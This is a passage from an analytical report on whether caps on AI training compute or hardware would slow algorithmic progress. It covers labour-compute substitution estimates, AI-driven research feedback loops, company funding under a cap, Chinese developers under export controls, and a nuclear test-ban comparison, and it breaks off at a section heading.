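(½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour, same compute | Unlimited labour, same compute | Same labour, 90% less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30× | No ceiling | 0.43× |
| 1 | 10× | No ceiling | 0.32× |
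| 0.83 | 6× | 32× | 0.28× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 0.18× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 0.1× |

In the top row, researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments by thinking more, for instance by designing each one more carefully. In the bottom row, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, so additional researchers have to wait for chips. The ideas-production equation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

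Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise mostly from job postings and salary websites. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

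Their baseline model gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Their alternative model uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, calculated by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

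The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to the cost of staff. Compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace people. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with labour.

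Whitfill and Wu's paper gives good reason to consider both possibilities but little reason to choose between them, because neither estimate is solid. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, which is just on the complements side of 1. The alternative estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in all their checks, but its data are weaker. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

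### Getting more from the same chips

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries are mostly below 1. Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, unlimited labour would make it only about six times faster. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the elasticity for AI research is higher, most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would make the maximum speed at least 32 times the present one.

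Part of Davidson's case is that researchers need experiments, not chips as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson also answers the objection that only experiments close to frontier size are informative. He argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet progress hasn't slowed.

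He also doubts that factory data can be extrapolated this far. The data typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could raise that ratio by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Other forecasters surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one.

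A reader of Davidson's note added that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, one would have become a hard bottleneck long ago. Davidson accepted this as an objection to the simple model, but thought it was weaker if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two models also differ on this point.

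Davidson bases the lower end of his range largely on his judgement that a ceiling below ten times the present speed is implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He formed this judgement by talking to researchers and thinking through what abundant labour could do, such as stopping unpromising experiments early and optimising every layer of the software. This is weak support, and he calls the note rough.

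Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who were more worried about experiments. Interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that labour rises 900-fold. Most said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. They expected progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast. If the speed of progress rises as a power of labour, their estimates imply an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44. The AI Futures developers' exponent of 0.24 for human staff is within that range and implies a fivefold speed-up.

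But the interviewers told participants that experiment compute would keep growing at its recent rate and that the AI copies would have their own additional chips. Under a hardware cap, copies and experiments would have to share the same chips, so the speed-up would be smaller.

The scenario is closer to a per-run cap. The researchers expected abundant labour to help small experiments most, because writing the code for these often takes longer than running them. One said that talent limits fine-tuning more than compute does. Their estimates of how much a laboratory could gain by running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold.

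*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, uses a thought experiment to argue that labour has a large effect on AI progress. It compares a normal AI developer with a company that has as much compute but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the working time and no researchers of above-median ability. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal developer would match this company's progress in at most a tenth of the time. They argue that if a shortage of labour slows progress that much, a company with 50 times the normal staff and 50 times the working time should do far better than a normal one. But this company, unlike the understaffed one, would have no idle chips, so the conclusion doesn't follow if the extra staff soon run out of useful experiments to analyse.

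Coordination could limit AI labour as well. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a field's tools for dividing and combining work limit how much research effort it can use. If AI researchers become so plentiful that coordination is the bottleneck, a hardware cap could remove many of them without slowing research much.

### How much AI systems do now

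The figures for full automation don't apply yet. Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the company published only totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings.

Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that the companies themselves have reported. Anthropic staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues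 had no figures for how much companies spend on this, so the growth could have started from almost nothing.

Outside evidence suggests more modest gains. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity to be 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI. An earlier METR study of experienced open-source developers found that AI tools from early 2025 made them less productive, though the tools have improved a great deal since. Trehan and Chopra (2026) studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in how ideas were chosen and carried out.

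Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, uses public evidence to divide the work similarly in *Automating AI Research*. Clark thinks everything is in place to automate the engineering side of AI development, and that models may become creative enough to supply original research ideas if scaling continues. A per-run cap would stop that scaling.

Negotiators will need better data than this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks mainly test software engineering and don't show how much AI speeds up real projects. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, which could cover how companies divide their compute and how much of their research budget goes to capital. A treaty could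 require the same reports.

### Could research speed up on a fixed stock of chips?

Better algorithms make AI systems better at research, and those systems then find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions this loop would keep accelerating progress without more compute or human staff. If it did, freezing the number of chips would not slow research for long.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With training compute held constant, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. Based on past trends, they also assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

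Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if staff have since become four times as productive, their productivity has grown only 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The loop is therefore probably below the threshold, although Cunningham and colleagues believe it is getting stronger.

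A loop below the threshold can still weaken a freeze considerably. At 9% per point, help from AI offsets a little over half of the slowdown that comes from ideas getting harder to find. In the freeze formula, this lowers β from 0.4 to about 0.17. After five years of constant compute, algorithms would then be about 47 times as efficient, instead of 18 times. At the 15% threshold, the freeze would not slow progress, and algorithms would improve the full 243-fold. The 47-fold figure is probably too high for current systems, because it assumes that the staff's own estimate is accurate and that their productivity accounts for all research effort.

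*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also holds chips and human staff constant, but sets two conditions for the loop. AI systems must take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't hold up the rest of the research. The compute needed to run these systems must also fall fast enough that the same chips can support a growing number of them. Each condition holds if its rate of return is above 1. The paper estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for running efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient to run.

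Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations, though the paper warns against reading that figure as a probability. Running efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is more likely to be the limit and is the better target for anyone who wants to slow the loop. However, the model leaves out experiment compute. If experiments are the bottleneck, as most of the interviewed researchers expected, the model makes acceleration look easier than it would be.

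### Which caps automation strengthens

A hardware cap that cuts existing holdings slows progress more as AI systems take over research. A tenfold cut slows progress about 2.5-fold when people do the work, and 4- to 6-fold under full automation with the exponents of 0.64 and 0.78. At today's level of automation, an exponent near 0.5 still seems reasonable.

Only stopping growth in the number of chips becomes a less dependable way to slow progress when AI systems do the research. Each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments, and if this feedback loop passes the threshold, progress could speed up without any new chips.

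A yearly budget that counts only training compute does not limit AI labour. Automating research would make such a budget much weaker if labour can replace experiments, but would make little difference if it can't.

A per-run cap on its own does less and less to slow research, since it leaves in place the AI systems doing the research and the chips they run on. But it does interrupt the loop in which AI systems build better successors. Suppose the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the cap is 10^24. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the cap stays fixed, developers need about four years before a legal training run can match the old model. If the cap falls as fast as algorithms improve, new models never catch up. Further training of the old model, which MIRI's draft treaty allows within limits, could still improve it.

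How well a per-run cap works therefore depends on how capable AI systems are when it starts. If they can only assist people, the speed of research will still depend on human researchers. If they can already do most of the research, the treaty leaves them free to work on efficiency with every chip available. Some could also do this work in secret, because running a finished model takes only a handful of chips.

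## Estimate what a cap does to research funding

The leading AI companies pay for research partly with money from investors, who expect sales to multiply. If a cap stops developers from training larger models, they will have less to sell in a few years, so investors could expect slower revenue growth and put in less money. Companies would then hire fewer researchers and run fewer experiments. Economists have also described an opposite effect, in which scarcity makes efficiency research more valuable. Nobody has measured either effect for a cap on AI, so the estimate has to rely on company accounts and on what happened in other industries.

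### From a cap to a smaller research budget

Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). But a treaty would hold its rivals to the same limit, and a company can keep its customers without improving on its own old models. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its competitors' models. Under a cap, no competitor could pull ahead by training a larger model.

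Sales could also grow without better models, since many potential customers barely use the existing ones. How much revenue a cap costs depends on what customers value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, while the other wants to hand over ever longer tasks. Correctness can't exceed 100%, so the first engineer gains less and less from larger models and would lose little without them. The second would keep paying for improvement, and developers would lose that revenue under a cap.

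Profits may fall even if sales hold up, because when the leaders can't move ahead, cheaper rivals catch up and prices fall. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts already cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

Epoch AI argues that investors fund computing power in steps because the returns are so uncertain, and check whether each step paid off before funding the next. A cap would therefore reduce funding at the next decision, which could be soon. But a company with plenty of cash can do without the next investment, and its managers can cut marketing before research. Shareholders may not be able to stop them. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders planned to keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the company went public.

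### How much depends on growth

OpenAI's spending plans depend heavily on revenue growth. The company expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a total of about $840 billion over the five years, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). If revenue stayed at $36 billion a year, the total would be $180 billion, so almost four-fifths of the expected revenue comes from growth. Over the same period OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure, which it couldn't afford if revenue stayed flat.

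OpenAI also needs outside money now. A later report, CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), implies that the company is spending roughly $80 billion this year. It would have to cut that by more than half to live within its revenue.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is 22 times its annualized revenue, so they were paying mostly for growth. But Anthropic doesn't need them to stay enthusiastic. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so customers had covered most of its costs.

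Anthropic's contracts would also delay a fall in research compute. Observer puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company's current yearly revenue. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more. Together these would cover three years of payments at that rate without any revenue.

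According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their chips. It would save nothing on those contracts by leaving the chips idle, so it might as well run experiments on them.

Anthropic could give up other parts of its compute more easily. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months of the year. This implies a bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that $5.0 billion, about half of that, went on short-term commitments. From early 2027, Anthropic can also cancel its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice. That contract is worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

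But if one company stopped renting chips, their owners would rent them to someone else, probably for less. Under a per-run cap, that could help smaller laboratories do more research. A drop in investment would shrink the world's stock of chips only later, as old ones wore out without being replaced.

### A budget cut with level revenue

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show how a loss of growth could affect research. Revenue was $16.29 billion and the operating loss was $0.69 billion, so costs were $16.98 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to compute for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

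Suppose a cap holds revenue at this level, and shareholders who no longer expect growth want an operating profit of 20% of revenue, or $3.26 billion. Costs would then have to fall by $3.95 billion. Taking the whole cut from the $5.93 billion budget would reduce it by two-thirds, to $1.98 billion.

With the exponent of 0.4 on compute estimated earlier, and no change in staff, research effort falls to

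(1.98 / 5.93)^0.4 ≈ 0.64

of its former level. An efficiency gain of 3× a year drops to about 2× at first. If Anthropic also dismisses two-thirds of its researchers, effort halves and the gain drops to 1.7×. But if other departments bear half of the savings and no researchers leave, effort falls by only 15% and efficiency still improves 2.5× a year.

The last case seems most plausible to me for a company like Anthropic, because efficiency would be one of the few ways left to compete. OpenAI would have to make deeper cuts. Given the contracts and cash reserves, negotiators shouldn't count on any slowdown from lost funding in the first year or two.

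### When scarcity makes efficiency more valuable

The opposite mechanism is induced innovation. The economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to others, people have more reason to invent ways of using less of it.

The best-known test is David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), which used American patents from 1970 to 1994, when energy prices rose steeply and then fell. In the long run, a 10% rise in energy prices increased energy patents' share of all patents by about 3.5%. At that rate, doubling the price raises the share by 28%. About half of the effect came within five years. Patenting also depended on whether earlier inventions gave researchers something useful to build on.

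Popp's result supports the idea that research would shift towards efficiency, but the effect is modest compared with the budget cut just described. If a laboratory cuts its research budget by two-thirds, efficiency research keeps all its funding only if its share of the budget triples. That is impossible if the share is already more than a third, and companies don't publish it. On Popp's estimate, the price would have to rise 22-fold to triple the share. The comparison is only a rough guide, because such a large price increase is far outside his data and a legal limit may motivate researchers more than a high price does.

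CSET expected a similar shift in AI when it predicted that compute growth would soon slow. It thought researchers would turn to more efficient methods and to specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but that these probably wouldn't fully make up for the slowdown. The slowdown hasn't come, so the forecast remains largely untested, although DeepSeek's efficiency work under chip shortages offers some evidence.

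What becomes scarce also depends on the type of cap. A per-run cap leaves chips plentiful, so it rewards methods that get more out of 10^24 FLOP but adds no reason to save chip time. A hardware cap rewards any method that saves chip time, including more efficient ways to serve customers.

A company that has reached a per-run compute cap can improve its product only by making its algorithms more efficient or by letting its models reason for longer, which costs more. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company under a fixed cap would need about four years to achieve that. If the cap falls as fast as algorithms improve, customers see no improvement from the research.

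Companies would still have a strong reason to continue efficiency research. If rivals made their algorithms 3× more efficient each year, a company that stopped improving its own would fall behind by a factor of three annually, while one that achieved 4× would gain a third on them. Competition could therefore sustain this research even if the industry's products stopped improving, but companies would have to fund it from revenue that wasn't growing.

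### Which research would keep its funding

A cap changes the value of some kinds of research far more than others.

| Research | Value under a per-run cap | Value under a hardware cap | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting more from a training run at the cap | Higher | Higher | AI companies and their investors |
| Serving existing models more cheaply | About the same | Higher | Companies, from sales |
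| Training across very large clusters | Close to zero | Close to zero, unless the cap allows such clusters | Probably nobody |
| Academic research | About the same | About the same | Universities and public grants |

Making models cheaper to serve is the safest commercial investment because it pays off without any new model. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue, so it could have saved at most that much directly. The larger benefit is being able to serve more people. Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through both lower prices and better efficiency. If efficiency accounted for the whole reduction, the same chips could do two-thirds more work.

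Some of this research also helps training. Mixture-of-experts models need fewer operations per token in both training and use, and faster text generation speeds up reinforcement learning. But FlashAttention mainly makes better use of a chip without reducing the number of operations much. Because a cap limits operations, FlashAttention saves money but allows hardly any additional training under the cap. Developers also cut serving costs by training small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which uses extra training compute. Serving costs and training efficiency may therefore not improve at the same rate.

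Methods for training across very large clusters, which make up about a fifth of Barnett's catalogue, would no longer be needed. That would free engineers for other work.

Universities and governments fund most academic research, so it could sustain some progress even if commercial funding collapsed. Academics might also benefit from cheaper chips, or from hiring researchers that companies had laid off.

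### Industries that lost their main way to improve

Europe's experience with genetically modified crops suggests that a compute cap could reduce research funding. From the late 1990s until 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, though farmers could still grow some that it had already approved. A report for the European Commission, *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe* (2003), found that applications to run field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. Around three-fifths of the companies that answered its survey had cancelled research projects. The report didn't establish how much total spending fell. Companies could also move their work to America, an option that an international treaty would remove, so the global effect of a compute cap could be larger.

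By contrast, manufacturers kept making passenger aircraft more efficient after the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed much of the market for faster airliners. Kharina and Rutherford, in *Fuel Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (2015), estimate that the average fuel use of new jets fell by about 45% between 1968 and 2014. This figure measures the results of the research rather than spending on it, and supersonic travel might have failed commercially even without the ban. Airlines also kept buying new aircraft, and fuel was a large enough expense that they would pay for more efficient ones.

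The better precedent for AI depends on the level of the cap. If the cap is close to the size of today's largest runs, developers can still release better models by improving efficiency, much as aircraft makers could still sell more economical planes. If it is 100 times lower, then for several years any model trained from scratch will be worse than those already on sale. Developers would then be more like the European seed companies, which could still sell some old products but had little prospect of selling new ones.

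## Compare with Chinese developers under chip export controls

Chinese AI companies have had restricted access to advanced chips since October 2022, which makes them the nearest real case of AI research under a compute cap. Their best models have stayed within months of the best American models. That could mean that researchers who are short of chips find better methods faster, or that following a leader takes much less compute than leading. If the second explanation is right, the Chinese case is weaker evidence about a global cap, which would hold back the leader too.

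### A leaky hardware cap

The first American rule required licences for chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. It also covered computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H800, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has slower links, and sold it in China without a licence. In October 2023 the American government extended the controls to the H800 and tried to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through affiliates abroad. Many of them then rented computing power in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

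The government tightened the rules again in December 2024, then loosened them in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of sales to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H100. China in effect blocked H200 imports to help its own chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Nvidia said in November that it had halted the sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

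Later that month, the United States extended its controls to rented chips. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies large amounts of computing power. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Running at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 9×10^24 FLOP a year, enough for nine training runs at the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

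A Washington think tank quoted by Hindustan Times estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute from chips rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. So the controls made compute scarcer but didn't stop its growth, and they never limited the size of a training run. DeepSeek's main training run grew from about 3×10^24 FLOP for V3 to 10^25 for V4.

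### What DeepSeek's methods saved

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report. The H800 was made to comply with the export rules, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's use of it as an adjustment to the controls. DeepSeek also had older A100s, because its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of 10,000 of them before the controls began.

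One of V3's best-known methods, Multi-head Latent Attention, saves memory. A transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read. With V3's 128 attention heads and 128 numbers per head, ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version of 512 numbers, plus 64 for word order, and computes the keys and values from those. This takes about 1/57 of the memory, so the same chip can serve more users or handle longer texts.

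DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design saves computation by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is smaller than that, because a model that used all its parameters would also perform better.

This design creates a problem on H800s because the experts (the parts of the network, only some of which process each token) sit on different chips, so data about each token has to travel over slow links. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving.

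Finally, DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in an 8-bit number format. That format takes half as much memory as the usual 16-bit one, and the chip can run up to twice as fast. In the company's tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

| Method | Main saving | Fewer training FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head Latent Attention | Memory when the model generates text | Hardly |
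| Mixture-of-experts | Operations per token | Yes |
| Limits on servers per token, overlapping work | Time spent waiting for data | No |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory per operation | No |

Most of these methods would help a lab under a hardware cap, because they get more work out of each chip. But a per-run cap limits the number of operations, and only the mixture-of-experts design greatly reduces that number. DeepSeek's success with slow chips is therefore weak evidence that a per-run cap would have to be lowered quickly.

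A shortage of advanced chips motivated some of this work. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they avoided one common way of splitting a model across chips during training because the links between H800 chips were too slow for it.

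The link to export controls is weaker for the other methods. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts language models before the controls existed, and any company with many users wants to save memory. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that scarcity also makes researchers more willing to take risks. A failed method wastes less money when the training run is small, so laboratories with little compute can try ideas that richer ones avoid.

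The cost DeepSeek reported for training V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data, so it doesn't measure what it takes to find such methods. The company said that training took 2.788 million H800-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. If final training was between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute spending, the range Denain and Wu found at three other companies, that spending would total $25 million to $58 million. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 leaves out the cost of V3.

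### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI puts that gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

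The outlook for Chinese models worsened in the second half of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and a day later scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it ranked third on another index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind their competitors.

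A seven-month lag seems short for companies with so much less compute. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It also estimates that DeepSeek used 4×10^24 FLOP to train R1, which came close to matching OpenAI's o1. Its estimate for o1, which is speculative, is 4×10^25 FLOP.

But a tenfold disadvantage is worth less time than it seems. If frontier training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, then in seven months the frontier advances by the equivalent of

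(5 × 3)^(7/12) ≈ 4.9

times more compute. A developer with a tenth of the compute therefore needs methods only about twice as efficient as the leader's to stay seven months behind. If algorithms improve 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, it needs no advantage at all.

Little evidence suggests that scarcity has made Chinese developers exceptionally efficient. Liang estimated in the 2024 interview that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Using data up to March 2025, Mertens and colleagues find that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Microsoft got 60.5 times as much, although companies that concentrate on small models may do better on this measure.

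The lag is also weak evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress. If Chinese compute has grown about as fast as American compute, which Epoch AI weakly suspects, a steady lag implies that efficiency has improved about equally fast on both sides. But Chinese developers' improvement includes what they learned from abroad, so their own research may have advanced much more slowly. No one knows how their models would compare if they had been able to buy chips freely.

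### Learning from the leader

Chinese developers can learn from foreign companies by reading their papers, working out how a released model was probably made, and training on its answers. Knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some using several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, even though DeepMind had published only limited details.

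Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold compute gap. Developers who copy still need time to find out what works and to train a new model, and the leaders can copy good ideas from them too. Epoch AI considers distillation more powerful, and tentatively estimates that it makes training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks. That would exceed the twofold advantage calculated above, so distillation alone could explain why Chinese models are only seven months behind.

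Distillation also takes little compute. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 8×10^20 FLOP. When DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on difficult science questions, against 71.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 33.8% on the science questions, so distillation works much less well in very small models.

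Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design. But people familiar with the companies told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai. If so, access to foreign models was contributing to their progress.

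### Does compute hold them back?

Chinese executives think a shortage of computing power slows their progress. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come later. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Tang Jie of Z.ai said earlier in 2026 that the gap with American AI might be widening, although by the summer he was predicting that a Chinese company would soon match Fable. Executives have reasons to blame late models on chips, but Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, also says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that compute shortages leave researchers less free to try new ideas.

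Moonshot's plans provide the closest thing to a numerical estimate of the slowdown. The company has released a major model about every six months, and a person familiar with its operations said it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. With the exponents of 0.4 to 0.5 estimated earlier, research would run at half speed if Moonshot lost 75–82% of its compute. It is plausible that a company that prefers to rent abroad has that much of its compute overseas, but outsiders don't know the true share. Release dates also depend on how long the final training run takes, so this is at best a loose check on the exponents.

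Z.ai is an example of how a compute shortage changes what developers work on. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Instead it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company claims this model can match others three or four times its size. If so, Z.ai's researchers found a substantial efficiency gain while they were waiting to finish the larger model.

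*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that export controls strengthened Chinese innovation. It cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But chip companies can lose customers or suppliers under the controls, which is a different problem from an AI laboratory lacking the compute it needs for experiments. Research spending and patents are also better measures of effort than of results.

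The rule on rented chips will be a harder test of Chinese developers, but it arrived just as American companies were getting better at blocking distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell how much of the delay comes from losing chips and how much from losing American models to distill from.

### What would change under a global cap

The Chinese case is fairly good evidence that scarcity redirects research towards whatever is scarce. It doesn't show that total progress continues unaffected, because Chinese developers had help that a global cap would remove. Under a treaty, nobody could legally train a larger model to show that a new method works at scale or to teach smaller models better.

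Demand would also be different under a cap. A Chinese company that catches up with the frontier has a better product to sell. Hindustan Times notes that unprofitable developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A low cap could prevent those releases.

In other ways, the Chinese experience may make a cap look more damaging to research than it would be. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. A global cap would give the much larger American teams the same reason to work on efficiency, and they could keep learning from one another. A per-run cap would also leave them with all their chips, whereas Chinese researchers have had too few for the experiments they wanted to run.

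## Compare with nuclear weapons design under test bans

Chinese AI developers have been short of chips, but no rule has limited the size of their training runs. By contrast, governments restricted nuclear weapons designers' largest experiments from 1963 on and eventually, in most countries, stopped nuclear explosions altogether. The designers kept their laboratories and computers, and could still run any experiment small enough to be legal. If weapons kept improving through theory, simulation and small experiments alone, AI methods might keep improving under a per-run cap.

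Nuclear weapons designers continued to produce new warheads while they could still run moderate-sized tests. Since explosive testing stopped, they have maintained and modified existing designs, but they probably couldn't field a radically new one with confidence.

### The limits, from 1963 to 1996

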